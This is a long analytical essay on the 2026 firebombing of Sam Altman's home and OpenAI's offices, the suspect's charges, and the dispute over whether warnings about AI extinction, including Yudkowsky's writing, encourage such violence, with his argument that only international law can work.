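Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, the same morning. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), written by an FBI agent, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. he threw the Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. About 80 minutes later, it says, he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

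The main evidence of his motive is a three-part document that police found on him. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. In the second, he discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived. In the affidavit, Agent Villalobos names no author, book or group as an influence on the suspect. This proves little, because such an affidavit only has to show probable cause, and the agent left out facts that were not needed for that.

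Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

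The man accused of attacking Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder on May 5 (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and suspected she might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

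On July 8 a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. Ward said that the defense was not pursuing diversion for the time being, and that he had been in acute psychosis during the attack. No court had yet tested her account or the prosecutors'.

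Much less is known about the shooting two days after the firebombing. Officers went to Altman's neighborhood at about 3 a.m. on April 12 to investigate "possible shots fired" and learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a house. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) reports that officers detained a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man and seized three firearms. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026), police said the shots had hit Altman's home, but it was unclear whether the suspects had aimed at it.

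Some of the coverage implied that the shooting was aimed at Altman's home. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) does so in its headline, but reports that police gave no motive and did not mention Altman. The shooting is not evidence of how AI safety rhetoric affects people unless someone first shows that it was connected to AI.

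### What the accusers cited

White House adviser Sriram Krishnan tweeted, "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies.'" Robert Wright quotes this and several other accusations in his newsletter article *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026).

Krishnan got the title wrong, and the mistake affects his argument. The book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say "anyone" because they think a superintelligence built by any company in any country would be fatal. Someone who accepts that has no reason to think that killing the head of one company would save the world, since another company would carry on. So the attack doesn't follow logically from the title. It would make somewhat more sense if only one group could build superintelligence, which is closer to what Krishnan's "we" suggests.

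According to Wright, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, linked the attack more loosely to "the Doomers", whose picture of humanity he called "very, very negative and dark", and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Weiss-Blatt, whose estimates of the movement's funding Sacks had used, read the suspect's posts on the chat platform Discord and concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

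Altman instead blamed a long New Yorker article, published a few days before the attack, in which many unnamed people called him deceitful. In a blog post after the firebombing, he called the article "incendiary" and reflected on "the power of words and narratives". But Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel by April 6, according to Maxwell, so the article may have appeared too late to have prompted his trip.

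None of these statements mentions airstrikes. The airstrike sentence came up elsewhere in the quarrel, as in Shapira's argument with Alioto.

People who cite the airstrike sentence accuse Yudkowsky of calling for violence, while people who cite the title object to a prediction. He could answer the first group by withdrawing the proposal or explaining who was supposed to carry it out. If he believes the prediction, he can't withdraw it without lying, and if it is true, everybody needs to hear it. Lehane's complaint would apply equally to someone who expected AI to kill everyone but opposed any government's use of force.

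### Whether talk of extinction radicalizes people

The causal argument can be made even if no one called for violence. A young man reads that AI will soon kill everyone he loves, learns the names of the people building it, and sees that governments are doing little to stop them. An attack begins to look to him like self-defense. Each thing he read may have been sincere and peaceful, but together they may still have led him to attack Altman's home.

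There is some evidence for this. Moreno-Gama's document has a section on extinction, and in a Substack newsletter said to be his, he predicted that AI would wipe out humanity, as Fortune reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Fortune's profile of him, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), has "20 year old ai doomer" in its web address. It is hard to imagine him choosing Altman if he had never heard that AI was dangerous.

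But if Ward is right about the psychosis, the attacker might have fixed on some other fear and some other victim had AI not been in the news. The warnings would then explain why he went to Altman's house, but not why he attacked anybody. Ward has an obvious interest in claiming psychosis, and the hotel bookings and the list of addresses point to some planning, though people in psychosis can plan too.

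Defenders of AI safety point out that almost everyone who hears these warnings attacks nobody, but the warnings could still raise the risk of violence, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Showing that they do would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who did not. Weiss-Blatt's reading of one man's posts is useful because it can show what he believed and when, but it doesn't provide that comparison.

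Other grievances can lead to violence. Earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers". The note could reflect ordinary local opposition or fear of extinction. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Altman's attacker was most likely a disturbed individual. But he also saw a parallel with the decades around 1900, when technology also changed faster than institutions could and workers came to resent the men who owned the factories.

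One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to the attack had heard that two protest groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had explicitly rejected the suspect's open interest in violence. If this secondhand account is true, the organized movement did what people ask of it, but the warnings about AI reached people it could not restrain.

The accusation also applies to the AI companies. Altman and other heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In his post after the firebombing, Altman wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI were justified, though he also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". If Lehane thinks such ideas have consequences, he has to count his own employer among those who spread them. He could reply that calling extinction nearly certain is different from calling it possible, because it leads to despair, which is more likely to push someone into violence.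 That is plausible, but it is a criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence and wouldn't justify blaming everyone who takes the risk seriously.

If words can push an unstable person into violence, as the accusers believe, then critics who spread the shorthand "bomb the data centers" were taking a risk too. The TIME essay describes governments enforcing a ban, which a lone attacker cannot imitate. Someone who knows only the shorthand may conclude that a leading figure in AI safety approves of bombs. Nothing in the complaint shows that Moreno-Gama had come across either the essay or the shorthand, and he attacked a home and an office, not a data center.

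### Wright's reply

Wright thinks people can discuss what causes violence without blaming every writer who influenced an attacker. In his view, writers and speakers are not morally responsible when a stranger reacts to their words by doing something they neither support nor meant to encourage, and making them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. He still considers it useful to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely, because conscientious people can then choose their words better.

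He then points at Silicon Valley, citing an episode of the podcast *All In*, which Sacks co-hosts, about Anthropic's Mythos. This AI model had found security holes in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with other companies so they could fix their software. The investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic on the podcast and said "they didn't need government to hold their hand on this". Gerstner agreed that releasing the model would have wreaked havoc, but was content to leave the next such decision to whichever company faced it. His firm owned stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI worth billions of dollars.

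Wright suspects that watching rich men win the argument over regulation with self-serving claims drives some people crazy, perhaps literally in the case of Altman's attacker, and makes them lose faith in ordinary politics. He mentions that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigned against Bores. He doesn't hold Brockman responsible for the firebombing, but he sees no reason to consider Yudkowsky's arguments a bigger cause than the belief that men like Brockman keep those arguments from getting a fair hearing.

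Wright is speculating about the suspect's mind as much as Krishnan was, and with less evidence. The document in the complaint has a section on extinction but, as far as the agent describes it, none on lobbying. Still, Wright is right to include despair about politics among the causes. A person who expects a disaster but thinks a law could prevent it has a better option than violence. If so, OpenAI's leaders could make violence less likely by giving regulation a fair hearing, as well as by asking their critics to calm down.

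### Why Yudkowsky says only law can work

Yudkowsky answered the accusations in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he also complains of being misquoted. He begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's claim that all taxes rest on a gun held to somebody's head. As a young libertarian, Yudkowsky took this to mean that government is violence. He still thinks this is partly right, but he now cares more about whether people can predict the violence and avoid it. People can avoid being shot by paying their taxes. Even a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest under an unjust law knows how to stay alive, unlike someone living among bandits.

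He had drawn a similar line between law and violence in 2023. The 2026 essay explains much more fully why an attack on one person or company could not stop AI. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought, because Nvidia already has more customers than it can supply. If a leading researcher died, someone else would make the same discoveries a few months later.

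In much other activism, he writes, half a victory is worth about half as much as a whole one. Blocking a single coal plant, for example, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In his view, a ban therefore has to apply everywhere, and only governments acting together can impose one.

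He applies the same reasoning to lawful measures he considers too local. When some politicians asked him about their proposed national ban on new data centers, he said a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

Yudkowsky responds to people who assume that anyone desperate enough must turn to violence. If a parent whose child has terminal cancer killed a hundred puppies, he argues, the child would still have cancer. He also points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They built a coalition and then an international system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were sincere.

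Spelling out the airstrike was part of the same approach, because a threat prevents a war only if the other side understands it. He mentions a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite warnings himself and mistook the courtesy for weakness. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

A commenter disputed the first example, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If that is right, plainer English might not have helped, because Hitler did not believe the threat. Yudkowsky's policy has the same weakness, since a government outside the ban could understand the warning and still doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a data center.

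He also accuses some accelerationists, though he grants they are only a few, of taunting people who fear extinction for not being violent. He tells young readers that the taunts prove violence wouldn't help their side, since nobody goads an opponent into doing something useful to them. He rejects the idea that critics of AI should keep quiet in case an unstable listener does something terrible. He writes that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and already do, but that mental illness is too common for this to work every time.

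### "It would not work" and "it is wrong"

The most persistent objection to Yudkowsky concerns his choice of argument. He writes that he could say his allies are good people with morals, but that this would not convince everyone, whereas one answer works for all readers: "It would not work." Some readers then asked whether he would approve of terrorism that did work. According to a commenter on the essay, he said no on Twitter and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", which argues that people so easily convince themselves a harmful act serves the greater good that they shouldn't trust themselves when they reach that conclusion.

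The same commenter suggested that the practical argument makes people uneasy because most people have a simple rule against murder and expect others to state it simply. Someone who argues at length about consequences seems not to be bound by the rule, and listeners can't tell what that person might justify next. The commenter suspected that the rule has a deeper justification, because people need to be able to trust one another even at the end of the world, but wasn't confident of proving it.

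The argument's reliance on claims about what works is a more serious problem than how it sounds, because readers can dispute the facts behind those claims. One commenter said that any act that truly lowers the chance of extinction is legitimate, then argued that the best researchers are hard to replace and that only the United States is racing. Others replied that China is only a year or two behind and that attacks would weaken the safety teams inside companies and make a treaty harder to reach. These replies are better than the argument they answer, but someone who thinks murder is wrong would not need to settle these facts to reject it.

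Yudkowsky's claim that a partial slowdown achieves almost nothing is also questionable. Another commenter, who was defending local political campaigns and not violence, pointed out that if Google closed its laboratory, the world might gain months to pass laws or make AI safer. But if a few months are worth having, Yudkowsky can't argue against an attack merely by saying that AI research would continue. He also has to show that the backlash would do more harm than the delay would do good.

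He does say this, citing statistics that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones don't, but only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire. Another doubted the studies because few researchers want to publish a paper showing that violence works. The first commenter also admitted that there was no good direct evidence on movements in which most members are peaceful and a few are not, the relevant case here.

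So the practical argument is probably correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. He would have done better to say early in the essay that trying to kill Altman was wrong, and then explain why it was also useless. He comes close to saying it was wrong near the end, where he hopes that Altman will have no "fire in the night" to fear and includes him among the people to save. A reader who reaches that passage can hardly think that Yudkowsky wants Altman dead, but people looking for a quotation often stop before then.

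The comparison with the puppies has a related fault. A sympathetic reader objected that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas the attacker evidently thought Altman was helping to cause the end of the world. A closer comparison would be a parent who attacks cigarette smokers to save a child who already has cancer. That parent makes the mistake a would-be attacker is likely to make, confusing someone who contributes to a problem with someone whose removal would solve it.

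### Governments that are not predictable

Other commenters accepted that predictable force is better than unpredictable force but denied that government force is always predictable. One cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld rules the king was breaking, not because Parliament was part of the state.

A commenter living in Russia had at first found the distinction puzzling. The authorities there, the commenter wrote, write laws that everyone will break and then choose whom to punish, so obeying the law doesn't keep anyone safe. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state". But his ban would also have to work in Russia and North Korea, where a law against building superintelligence could become one more excuse to arrest people. The commenter thought the ban might still hold in Russia. When the government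 failed to block VPNs, which people use to get around internet censorship, it ordered technology companies to cut off customers who used them, and the companies began to comply.

### Later coverage

The airstrike line did not become a regular part of reporting on the Altman case. Maxwell's article in June is about hotel records and a possible helper, and ABC7 San Francisco's report in July is mostly about the suspect's mental health. Neither mentions Yudkowsky, his book or airstrikes. Futurism brought up his proposal again at the end of August because of Stokes's report on bombing Chinese data centers, which was unrelated to the attack on Altman.
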